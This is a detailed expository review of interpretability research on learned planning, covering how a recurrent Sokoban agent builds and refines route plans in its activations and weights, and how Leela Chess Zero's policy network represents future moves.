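The researchers introduced the best case because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would get a box stuck, for example against a wall it would later have to leave. The best case does no better than three independent tries would, although the rule against deadlocks lowers it somewhat. If the agent's resistance were the main reason for the failures, at least one direction should work in nearly every position, and the best case should beat three independent tries. The average is therefore more informative. An effect of 49.3% on difficult levels is still strong evidence that the agent uses the box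 arrows, given how little effect the other probes had.

The interventions were necessary because a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the agent uses the information the probe finds. The next-box probe predicts fairly well which box the agent will move next, but changing the activations it reads altered the agent's action in only about one case in 18.

The two teams seem to disagree about the agent's own path: Bush and colleagues succeeded in up to 98.8% of levels, Taufeeque and colleagues in 7.1% of cases. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. In the agent-route levels, the player has a long walk before it reaches a box, so its walking route matters. Taufeeque and colleagues explain in their later paper on the network's weights that information about the player's path affects its actions only when it isn't pushing a box, and their earlier test did not separate the two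 situations. In the later paper they also edited the relevant parts of the memory directly, without a probe. This raised the best-case score for agent movement from 20.7% to 53.2%, but the score for box movement only from 82.5% to 86.3%, so the agent-direction probe had apparently missed much of what the network uses.

On hard levels, once the team stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, it usually worked out a better one and followed that. The network keeps revising its plan while it plays, as one would expect from the thinking-time results.

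### What changes during thinking time

Guez and colleagues inferred in 2019 that the DRC refines a plan when it has extra time. To check this, Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and decoded the plan after each of the 15 ticks. The F1 score for both agent and box directions rose over the ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same for box directions in their network, where the decoded routes also grew longer.

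These scores measure how well the plan predicts what the agent later does. They would rise if the network settled on a bad plan and stuck to it, so a rise alone doesn't show that the plan gets better. The agent also solves more levels after thinking, so improvement is the more likely explanation, but both results are averages, and the increases could come from different levels.

Bush and colleagues tested the agent on levels designed so that a greedy agent would fail. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. The corridors had four lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, and one, two and three steps for the three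 longer lengths, respectively.

The probes show a path for the player spreading along the corridor during the longer wait. The wait alone could reflect the time any kind of signal takes to travel that far. In the 14-square examples, the decoded plan at first has the player push the box onto the nearby target. During the thinking steps, a path for the player grows back from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the entrance, the plan for the first move changes, and the player pushes the box out of the way. The agent failed all of these example levels without thinking time and solved all of them with five thinking steps.

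The team then tried to produce the same result without the extra time. They used 200 levels of a similar design, all of which the agent failed by default, though it solved most of them after thinking. One intervention added an arrow for the player at the corridor entrance, as if the planned path already extended back that far. Another added an arrow pushing the first box aside. Either could make the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, if applied at the right layer. The player arrow worked well at layer 2, where the box arrow did no better than random vectors. The box arrow was more effective at layer 3.

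This is the most direct evidence that thinking time helps by improving the plan. In these levels, researchers can watch the missing piece of the plan appear during the wait or insert it themselves, and the agent changes its first push in both cases. A general improvement in the network's features would not explain why an arrow on a single square can have the same effect as several steps of computation. However, the levels are hand-made and all contain the same trap. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar-looking greedy mistakes on medium levels, but the evidence that thinking corrects them in the same way is less direct.

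### Plans at the start of a cycle

Taufeeque and colleagues had proposed that the agent paces in cycles because its plan isn't ready. If so, the plan should be worse than usual when a cycle begins. They tested this on the hard levels with the box-direction probe. Plans generally improve as a level goes on, so they compared each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another episode, when the agent was not cycling.

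| Measure | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (at the start of the cycle, or at a matching step) | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| Change in F1 per step | +0.96 | +0.60 |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The 17-point difference at the start is what the hypothesis predicts, and nobody could have seen it from the agent's movements. But the difference doesn't prove that the poor plan causes the pacing. The comparison steps came from randomly chosen episodes, so the levels with cycles may be harder, and a hard level could lead to both a poor plan and pacing.

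The plan also improved about 60% faster during cycles, gaining 0.96 points a step compared with 0.60 outside them. On medium levels the researchers found nearly the same ratio, with gains of 1.40 and 0.84. But the plan started lower during cycles, so it had more room to improve. At 51.1 it was 48.9 points short of a perfect score, and 0.96 is about 2.0% of that distance. Outside cycles it was 31.9 points short, and 0.60 is about 1.9% of that, so the plan improved at almost the same rate relative to the distance left.

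This is consistent with the idea that pacing gains time. There is no reason to expect the network to compute faster while the player walks in a circle, and it benefits because the player pushes no boxes in the meantime. But the benefit of a single cycle looks modest. At 0.96 points a step, six steps raise the score by about 6 points, only a third of the way to the level found outside cycles. The distributions for the two kinds of step also overlap, as one would expect if some cycles are accidental.

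They also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was currently in a cycle. Its F1 score was only 31, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes, so the network may not clearly represent that it is pacing. It could still pace usefully if it had learned to delay pushing until a route is strong enough.

### When the plan appears during training

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, cites Saphra's argument that studying only the finished network can lead researchers to mistake the function or origin of what they find in it. Bush and colleagues also studied checkpoints, copies of their network saved after every million training steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each checkpoint, because the correct arrows depend on how the agent behaves at that stage. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent could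 solve only when given five thinking steps.

The two measures were strongly correlated. The agent began to benefit reliably from thinking time only once the probes could read its future moves fairly well, and this held for the probes on every layer. The researchers also measured how much the plan improved between the first and fifteenth ticks at each checkpoint. Thinking improved the plan at the same checkpoints where it helped the agent solve more levels.

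The readable plans and the benefit appeared in the order that the planning explanation requires. If the benefit had appeared well before any readable plan, something else would have had to produce it, at least at that stage, and the result would have counted against the explanation.

But a correlation across checkpoints can't show that the plan produces the benefit. Nearly everything about a network improves early in training, and any two abilities that improve over the same period will be correlated. The 50 checkpoints also come from a single training run, so they aren't independent evidence. An untrained agent moves almost at random, so no probe could predict its moves far ahead. Part of the rise in the probes' F1 scores may therefore come from the agent's behaviour becoming more regular, whatever the network represents.

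The second correlation is more specific, because it concerns the plan's improvement during thinking time and not just its presence. It still doesn't show whether the agent was using the plan at each stage. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that representations become readable during training before they become causal. Repeating the route interventions at each checkpoint would show whether the same is true of the DRC. If the agent began to benefit from thinking time just when the arrows began to steer it, the case for a causal link would be much stronger. For now, that case depends mainly on the interventions in the finished network.

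### Smaller gains, shorter plans and another game

The size of the thinking-time gain is a poor guide to whether a network has a plan. Bush and colleagues trained two DRCs of other shapes for 100 million steps and found readable plans in both. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solved 5.3% more of the medium levels, but DRC(1,9) solved only 0.8% more. DRC(1,9)'s decoded plan also improved during the extra ticks, and interventions on the plan could steer the network, even though its behavioural gain was small enough that it might have been dismissed as noise.

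The smallest network, DRC(1,1), was puzzling in the behavioural work because it gained from thinking time, but the extra levels it solved did not have longer solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it too has a plan that improves during thinking steps. The plan is less accurate than DRC(3,3)'s, with an F1 of about 60 compared with 84, and noticeably worse for box moves far in the future. A network that can plan only a short way ahead would gain from thinking time without solving levels that need longer solutions.

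Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the agent approach direction when they defined it over the whole episode, as in Sokoban. After that definition failed, they experimented further and found that they could predict which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded squares tended to form connected paths, often leading to a pill that lets the player eat ghosts. The team calls these results "very preliminary" and could not tell whether the network stores directions or only the squares it will visit. The results give some support to the idea that DRCs can learn to represent future moves outside Sokoban, but the team reports no interventions for this game that would show whether the network uses these representations to choose its actions.

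## How the Sokoban agent's weights build a plan

The probes showed that the DRC's activations contain a map of routes and that changing the map can change the agent's moves, but they did not show how the network builds the map. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the DRC(3,3) from their earlier study. They reported the work in *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of the paper that Taufeeque and colleagues published at a 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

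### Channels that store a direction

Each of the DRC's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square. Each of these numbers, taken across all squares, forms a grid the size of the board called a *channel*. The network has 96 channels, and the team inspected them all by hand. Many channels mark the squares from which a box or the player will later move in a particular direction. For example, a strong activation at a square in a box-right channel means that if a box reaches that square, the player will push it right.

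| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The same for the player |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next move, at the player's square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next move, copied to every square |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
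| No label | 21 | Nothing the team could identify |

The first three groups make up the 59 *path channels*. Reading single channels worked at least as well as using sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split activations into separate meaningful features. Taufeeque and colleagues had trained such autoencoders in their earlier paper, and the features for the agent's next action scored 5.9 F1 points lower on average than the best single channels.

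Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will go right and the second down. The long-term channel holds the down move, while activity in the short-term right channel keeps that move out of the short-term down channel. Once the player has pushed the first box, this inhibition ends and the down move enters the short-term down channel. The plan therefore contains some information about order, which the probes' single arrow per square could not express.

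### How a path starts, grows and stops

The network updates its channels with *kernels*, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new value from the old values around it. It applies the same kernels at every square, so it can use a rule about pushing boxes anywhere on the board. At each tick, a layer calculates four intermediate grids, i, j, f and o, from the board, the layer below and its own previous output h. It then combines them square by square:

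c_new = f · c_old + i · j

h_new = o · tanh(c_new)

Here c is the layer's internal memory. When the team replaced c with its average value at the start of every step, the solve rate fell by 21%. Doing the same to h left the network unable to solve any level. The plan therefore persists mostly because the kernels keep recomputing it from h, which also lets the network change it at every tick.

A path begins with kernels that read the board directly and can detect objects up to four squares away. They activate squares ahead of a box, in the direction it could move, and squares leading up to a target. Other kernels start paths for the player. This produces several short segments that are not yet connected.

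*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen the segments. Some continue a path straight, forward from a box or backward from a target. Others pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which makes the path turn. The straight kernels have larger weights, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight. The team calls these kernels a transition model because they encode how a move changes a box's position. The name is reasonable for a single box, but the kernels don't predict the whole board after each push.

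On their own, the extension kernels would continue a path past its target or into a wall. Other kernels cancel this overshoot by adding negative values at targets, walls and squares next to boxes. The extension kernels also spread these negative values along the path, weakening it one square at a time. The network can therefore erase bad paths with the same weights it uses to extend paths, without a separate procedure for backtracking.

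Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square. If "right" is slightly stronger than "down", it weakens "down", which then suppresses "right" less, and the gap widens. The team call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. It does not apply to the long-term channels, so a move planned for later can remain active.

### A dead end in a small level

A simplified example shows how these parts work together. In the level below, P is the player, B the box, T the target and # a wall. Walls also surround the grid.

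```
     A  B  C  D  E
1    .  .  #  #  #
2    P  B  .  .  #
3    .  .  #  #  #
4    .  .  .  T  #
```

The box at B2 must go down twice and then right twice. The corridor to its right is a dead end, though it looks open. If the player pushes the box into it, the level is lost, because the player can't get past the box to push it back.

The table is a simplified example in which a path grows, or a negative value spreads, by one square per tick. Its activation strengths are invented, and it leaves out side branches. Two plus signs mean a stronger activation than one.

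| Tick | Right at B2, C2, D2 | Down at B2, B3 | Right at B4, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +, 0, 0 | +, 0 | 0, + |
| 2 | +, +, 0 | +, + | +, + |
| 3 | +, +, − | +, ++ | ++, + |
| 4 | +, 0, − | ++, ++ | ++, ++ |
| 5 | 0, −, − | ++, ++ | ++, ++ |

At tick 1, segments start at the box in both open directions, and another starts beside the target. By tick 2, the path down from the box has met the path back from the target, and the two begin to reinforce each other. At tick 3, the upper path reaches the wall at E2, which produces a negative value at D2, and that value spreads back to C2 at tick 4. At tick 5, "right" at B2 has lost its support from the corridor, and the stronger "down" suppresses it.

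The agent makes its first move after tick 3, when "right" and "down" are still equally strong at B2, so a small bias towards "right" would lose the level. One thinking step adds ticks 4 to 6, which are enough to prevent the mistake. The real network can be quicker, because its first segments may be several squares long and each of its three layers can extend a path within a tick.

Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same sequence in a 20×20 level, where the dead end lay on the path growing back from the target. The path went straight through a junction, turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative values then spread back to the junction, where a new path turned off and joined the one from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall.

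### From the route to the next move

Besides a route for each box, the plan needs a route for the player. Further kernels copy each planned push into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box. These channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the player to the box.

The local next-action channels then isolate the part of this path at the player's current square. The network copies the result across the whole board, and its final layers turn it into a move. After the move, the kernels that detect the player and the boxes contribute the opposite sign at their new positions. This deletes the step the agent just took and leaves the rest of the path in place.

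### Tests of the path channels and kernels

To find out where the network stores its plan between steps, the researchers removed the older memory from selected channels. They replaced those channels' activations with what the network would have produced from the previous observation alone, starting with a blank memory, which kept anything it could work out within one step. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels.

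Since the group of path channels is larger, the team repeated the test with 37 of them chosen at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. That is about four times the 10.5% loss from the same number of other channels, though 10.5% is still too large to ignore. The team suspect that some of the unlabelled channels act as rules of thumb on harder levels.

They also edited channels to make the agent take a different move, using 10,000 game steps. An edit counted as a success if it could produce any of the alternative moves.

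| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled | 99.7% |
| Next action, local | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

The next-action channels come just before the network's output, so their high scores confirm their labels but are weak evidence of planning. The box-movement score is stronger evidence because those channels represent whole routes. The agent-movement score is lower partly because the test included steps on which the player was pushing a box.

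A broader test of pruning used cases from 512 levels in which a path's activation at one square fell by more than half in a single step after the activation at a neighbouring square turned negative. Forcing the neighbour's activation to be positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. So the spread of negative values explains most long-term pruning. In short-term channels, negative values also come from competition between directions and from rules for avoiding deadlocks, and the team had not filtered these out.

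The evidence for the competition itself comes from a single hand-made level with two equally good routes. Normally both routes are active at first, and one dominates within two steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. This shows what those weights do on that board, but not how often such competition decides a move in ordinary levels.

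The first version of the paper analysed only one network. The team were fairly confident that other DRC(3,3)s learn the same algorithm, because separately trained ones play about equally well and benefit from extra time. But similar play is weak evidence for similar weights. For the published version, they also looked at four more networks, each trained from a different random starting point.

### Larger boards and stronger weights

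If the kernels apply the same local rules everywhere, they should also work on boards larger than the 10×10 grids used in training. The network's final part accepts only one board size, so for their earlier tests Taufeeque and colleagues had replaced that part, which has roughly 800,000 parameters, with a readout that has 135. Simple probes estimated the next action at each square, and a weighted combination of their outputs chose the move. On medium levels, this readout chose the same move as the original network 77.9% of the time.

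The modified agent played levels from 23 other collections without further training.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than 10×10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

Board size only partly explains the decline, because the collections also differ in difficulty. The agent solved 87% of a collection made for children but none of the 50 levels in another called "Sokoban". It still solved some boards with three to four times the area of those it had trained on, which it could not have done by memorising layouts.

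The later study also found that activation fades as a path gets longer, which probably explains why the agent fails on zigzag levels of 16×16 and larger. On a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end, the path's activation died out after 10 to 15 squares. The weights had only needed to connect boxes and targets on small boards.

The researchers therefore multiplied the kernels that update and maintain h by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and dead-end levels up to 40×40, where it had previously failed at 30×30. They kept the same simple readout, so it was probably not what had stopped the network at 16×16.

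The published paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix attributes the 40×40 result to a factor of 1.2 and shows a failure at 1.4. A network that amplifies paths too strongly can no longer erase bad ones, and at 1.4 the planned path got stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

The scaling result strongly supports the idea that fading paths cause the failures. It is weaker evidence for the role of the extension kernels in particular, because the researchers scaled all the kernels that act on h. Scaling only those of the path channels worked less well, so other parts of the network probably also help keep long paths from fading.

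### Which behaviour the mechanism explains

Extra thinking steps help because they run the kernels more times, which lets paths grow longer, segments connect and negative values travel back from dead ends. This explains the rise in plan length and accuracy that the probes had measured. Long routes need more ticks because activation has to spread along them.

The mechanism may also explain why the time the DRC needed was at most weakly related to the number of positions A* expands. A* examines alternatives one after another, so each extra branch adds work. The DRC extends every path at once, so the time it needs should depend mainly on the longest path it has to build or erase, rather than on the number of branches.

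Greedy mistakes make sense for a similar reason. A path to a nearby target connects early, gains strength and suppresses its rivals before a longer and better route is complete. The same competition could explain why the agent that Bush and colleagues studied sometimes kept an old route after they opened a shorter one, since the old path would already have been strong enough to suppress the new one. This mechanism is also consistent with their interventions, because adding an arrow at the start of a long route gives the extension kernels a segment to build on.

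Pacing is harder to explain. A weak or divided plan may leave the player without a clear next push, but the team describes no channel or kernel that delays pushing until the plan is ready. Their account therefore doesn't explain why the agent walks in a circle on one level and pushes a box too early on another.

The account also leaves out how the agent decides between boxes. To save steps, it sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to a second, then returns to the first. The researchers don't know how it times these switches. They also found that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

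### Does the agent search?

Bush and colleagues concluded from the plans they decoded that the agent uses a form of parallel bidirectional search. They saw several routes grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some levels, the early plan sent two boxes to the same target, and the network then redirected one of them. In one case, this left the target to a box that could not reach any other target. The network also connected boxes to targets on boards with no player, although it sometimes lost the plan after completing it. These examples come from small hand-made levels, five for each pattern, so they show that the network can do these things but not how regularly it does them.

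Taufeeque and colleagues initially leaned the other way, though with low confidence, partly because of the results from their probes for value. A probe on a whole layer explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the network's estimate of future reward. But it did almost as well with only the average activations across the board, so it may just have counted the squares on the planned route. Probes on single squares explained 41% to 79%, and the team saw no sign that these were reading the values of different plans.

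Their analysis of the weights revised part of this account by showing that, in the level with two equal routes, both routes were active at the same time before one eliminated the other. It also traced the growth of paths from both ends, which Bush and colleagues had inferred from examples, to particular kernels. The two groups trained their networks separately, so this agreement comes from studying two different systems.

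It is less clear whether the network evaluates its alternatives. The first version's title includes the phrase "finding a transition model and value function", and the paper argues that a path's strength acts as its value. Strength falls when a path meets an obstacle, and it helps decide which path survives. But in most planning programs, a value function estimates how good an outcome will be, for instance how much reward will follow.

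The team built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and started the network with both partly drawn in its memory. The network chose the longer route when each had two squares left to fill in, but the shorter route when the longer one had three left and the shorter one had two. Training penalises every step, so a value based on reward should favour the shorter route both times. The network instead favoured the path that reached the target first, or the one with more activation if both arrived together. The shorter path normally arrives first, so the agent appears to prefer short routes.

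The first version nevertheless described the DRC as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning, and said the paper pointed to its learned value function. The published abstract is more restrained, and its wording fits the evidence better. It mentions neither search nor a value function, and describes a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" with part of a transition model and a form of backtracking.

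Under the definition in the team's earlier paper, search must select among plans by their predicted outcomes, though the plans can be partial. The DRC generates alternative routes for a box and rejects those that run into obstacles. If checking whether a route is possible counts as predicting its outcome, this is a limited kind of search. But the researchers found no comparison between complete solutions for all four boxes, and they say the network considers each box separately. In one level from the earlier paper, the agent tried indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, a plan that a program comparing whole solutions would have rejected.

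## Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

Researchers studying the Sokoban agent had specific behaviours to explain. For Leela's policy network, the only behavioural evidence was its strong play, which could come from either look-ahead or pattern rules. Jenner and colleagues therefore used behaviour to choose what to study, comparing Leela with a much weaker network and selecting the puzzles that only Leela could solve.

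### How the team chose its puzzles

The team started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning first move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. In this research a "move" means a move by one player, so the first and third moves belong to the player solving the puzzle and the second to the opponent. The weaker network, Little Demon 2, has 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. The researchers kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

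- Little Demon 2 gave none of the player's moves in the line a probability above 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The first condition removes puzzles that fairly simple rules can solve. The second lets the researchers know which line to look for, since a network that fails a puzzle could be following any of many wrong lines. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong. The third condition leaves one obvious reply, so there is only one possible third move to look for.

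These conditions favour finding look-ahead. That is reasonable for showing that it exists, but the results don't show how often Leela uses it. The conditions also changed the mix of tactics. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the first and second moves land on the same square, compared with 47% of the original ones. This is usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. The team suggested that sacrifices are especially difficult for Little Demon 2.

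The effects found inside Leela are generally much stronger in puzzles of this kind, so averages over the filtered set probably overstate the effects in Lichess puzzles as a whole, and overstate those in complete games even more. The other 17%, about 3,800 puzzles, show mostly similar patterns but smaller effects.

### The square where the rook will give mate

In the puzzle introduced earlier, White gives up a knight to a pawn on g6 so that a rook can give checkmate on h4.

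Leela scores each move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve. If so, the activations at h4 should affect how Leela scores the knight move, even though neither the knight nor the pawn goes there.

To test this by activation patching, they needed a slightly altered version of each position. A program generated a few hundred alterations per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but lowered the weaker Little Demon 2's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. The log odds of a move with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). The program then chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least. In the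 example, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and Black's king, so a piece there would stop the mate.

The researchers then patched one square in one layer at a time. In the early layers, h6 has the largest effect because it is the only difference between the two boards. Around layer 10, h4 becomes important. In the last layers, g6 has the largest effect, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from that square. We would expect this order if Leela first computes whether the rook move succeeds and then uses the result to evaluate the knight move.

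The pattern also holds on average. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a demanding comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

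Individual puzzles vary a lot around the average. In *38.3*, a podcast interview about the work, Jenner told Filan (2024) that some puzzles show no effect at all. He thought he could explain many of these cases individually, but accepted that this might not convince readers.

Patching the target square of the opponent's move has no comparable effect when that square differs from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues were unsure why. They suggested, among other explanations, that removing the opponent's best reply from consideration would not make the first move look worse, so patching that square would not reduce the first move's probability.

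### Attention heads that connect the moves

If Leela uses the rook move to evaluate the knight move, its attention heads have to carry information from h4 to g6. Each of the 360 heads has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. Each weight controls how much information one square receives from the other.

When the team patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move in the line to an earlier one.

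Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or lower. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so this result is hard to explain as general damage.

L12H12 can't be the whole mechanism, though, since removing the connection has a smaller effect in most puzzles. When the first two moves have different target squares, the comparison reverses, and removing the other 4,095 weights does more harm than removing that one. The head may do something else in those positions.

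By inspecting examples, the team also identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, whose weights follow the moves of those pieces. Such heads are probably easy to learn, because Leela's input already includes, for each square, the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The researchers suspected that the network uses these heads partly to calculate what a piece would do after a future move.

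To test this, they took puzzles with lines longer than three moves. They blocked the information leaving the third move's target square, only in heads for the type of piece that makes that move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so the network could still represent the move itself. If the third move put a rook on h4, for example, the rook heads could no longer carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

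This evidence is more specific than the patching result. It shows that the square matters and that the network also needs the connections suited to the piece that will arrive there two moves later.

In the conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues also measured the effect on the network's estimate of its chance of winning, instead of the probability of the right move, and found similar results. This shows that the interventions affect Leela's assessment of the position as well as its choice of move, but it is not independent confirmation, because the two outputs share most of the network.

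### Reading the third move with a probe

None of these interventions reads a future move directly. For that, the team trained a probe modelled on the way L12H12 compares squares. Given the first move's target square t₁, it estimates the probability that the third move's target t₃ is square y:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y((U h_y) · (V h_{t₁}) + c)

Here h_y is the list of 768 activations at square y after a given layer, and h_{t₁} is the corresponding list for the first move's target. The learned matrices U and V reduce each list to 32 numbers, and the dot product measures how well the two shorter lists match. The softmax converts the 64 scores into probabilities. The learned constant c is the same for every square, so it does not affect the probabilities. The probe is *bilinear*, meaning the score is linear in each of the two lists. A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, starts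 from t₃ and predicts which square the piece will come from.

After layer 12, the first probe was right 92% of the time on puzzles it had not been trained on. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would give under 2%, so the board itself apparently provides some of the answer, but Leela's training accounts for most of the accuracy. The paper's abstract describes the 92% as predicting the best move two turns ahead, but the plotted result is for the target square alone.

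Being given t₁ helps the probe considerably, and the filter guarantees that there is one clear line to find. The probe would probably do worse in positions with several reasonable continuations.

The probe also hasn't led to an intervention like the ones that changed the Sokoban agent's route. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations often harms its play, but random changes can do similar damage. The team had no result in which adding a direction made Leela choose another move. The evidence for look-ahead in Leela therefore comes from a probe that identifies future moves and from separate interventions on the squares and connections those moves involve.

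### Could these be patterns that span several moves?

A network might depend on information about h4 without looking ahead. It could have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the king has no escape, a rook can reach h4 and nothing can block the file. This rule describes only the current board, but it involves the same squares as the winning line. Patching h4 would therefore disrupt the rule too, and a probe could learn to associate h4 with g6.

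L12H12 and the piece-movement heads are involved in many different puzzles, which suggests a shared mechanism rather than a separate rule for each tactic. But a sufficiently general set of rules would also share components, so the two explanations are not sharply distinct. A better test would be to retrain the network without examples of one tactic and see whether it could still find that tactic. None of the studies of Leela's internals described here did this.

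### Traces of the fifth and seventh moves

Diogo Cruz extended the analysis to longer lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He used the puzzles from the earlier study and about 2,200 new ones with lines of seven moves, and sorted them by which moves go to the same square. The knight sacrifice on g6 is a "112" puzzle because the first two moves go to one square and the third to another.

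The effect of patching the player's next target square depends greatly on the type of position. The table shows how it varies with the two preceding moves.

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the last square | Example for the fifth move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent moves to the square the player has just reached, then the player moves elsewhere | Strong | 11223 |
| ABC | All three moves go to different squares | Moderate | 11234 |
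| ACC | The player moves to the square the opponent has just reached | Weak | 11233 |

Cruz found this order for both the third and the fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. L12H12 behaves similarly, and in some puzzles it also carries information from the fifth move's square to the first's. If the network handles the same pattern in the same way at different depths, it is probably reusing a mechanism instead of storing a separate rule for each length of line. This is some evidence against the narrowest kind of pattern rule. However, the hypothesis came from the same puzzles that support it, and there are exceptions, such as the 12334 group.

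Different heads also matter in different positions. L12H12 has more effect when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more in longer lines without checkmate. No single head stands out in three-move puzzles where all the target squares are different.

Patching the square of the seventh move has only a small effect, and a probe predicts that move only slightly better than a probe on a random network does. Counting both players' moves, the seventh is the player's fourth, which would deliver a mate in four. Miłosz and colleagues found that a newer Leela network solves 58% of mates in five, where the final move is the ninth. The networks and puzzles differ, but this suggests that Leela can often start a long combination correctly without representing how it ends.

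In lines with five different target squares, Cruz could predict the opponent's two moves (the second and fourth) from the activations with high accuracy. But patching the target squares of those moves had no significant direct effect in any group where they differed from the player's target squares. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square doesn't capture.

### Does Leela compare different lines?

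All the results so far concern a single line of play, so they are evidence of look-ahead but not of search. To test whether Leela also considers alternative lines, Cruz searched about four million Lichess puzzles for positions in which it was divided between two first moves. Each move needed a probability of at least 30%, a clear continuation and its own target squares. He also excluded checkmates, because the network seems to treat them differently. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions, and the four groups for which he shows results contain 36 to 111 puzzles each.

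Patching the third-move square of either of the two lines often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. That square belongs to a later move in the line Leela did not choose, so the network must be processing information relevant to both lines.

It is less clear whether the network compares the two lines. Leela's move probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's. The result would look the same if the network examined each line separately and the final step favoured the higher score. L12H12 fits this account, because in these puzzles it seems to carry information within each line, not between lines. In a few hand-made positions with two different mates, its connections did cross from one line to the other, but Cruz could not find any such positions among the Lichess puzzles.

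Jenner described a more suggestive test to Filan. In a few puzzles with two ways to begin a mating attack, his team disrupted one of the first moves, and Leela still evaluated the position as winning. When they disrupted both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined. This is the expected result if the evaluation reflects that either line is enough to win. The team never published the test, because it was hard to find many suitable puzzles automatically.

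Lin and colleagues traced which internal features affect each candidate move in a newer Leela network. They found that the pathways for different moves run largely in parallel, and that the relevant information gradually gathers on each move's starting and target squares. Scoring several moves in parallel could be part of a search, but a network could also do this using only rules of thumb.

### What strong play had and had not suggested

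Before anyone looked inside Leela, its strong play suggested that it might do something like search. The internal evidence supports the weaker claim that, in selected tactical positions, information about at least one later move affects the current choice. Leela's play did not show how far ahead it looks, that it stores a future move mainly on the move's target square, or that one attention head connects two of the player's moves.

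Researchers still can't describe the full algorithm. Leela might work backward from an attractive final move to the moves that prepare it, or forward from each possible first move to what could follow. Jenner said in the interview with Filan that his team's experiments don't distinguish between these. Cruz acknowledges that his results can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

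We also don't know how much look-ahead contributes in ordinary positions, where there may be no forced line. Jenner guesses that the network always does some look-ahead, because mechanisms are probably hard to switch off completely, but that simpler rules often determine the move anyway. To test this, researchers would need a method that doesn't rely on a single known continuation.

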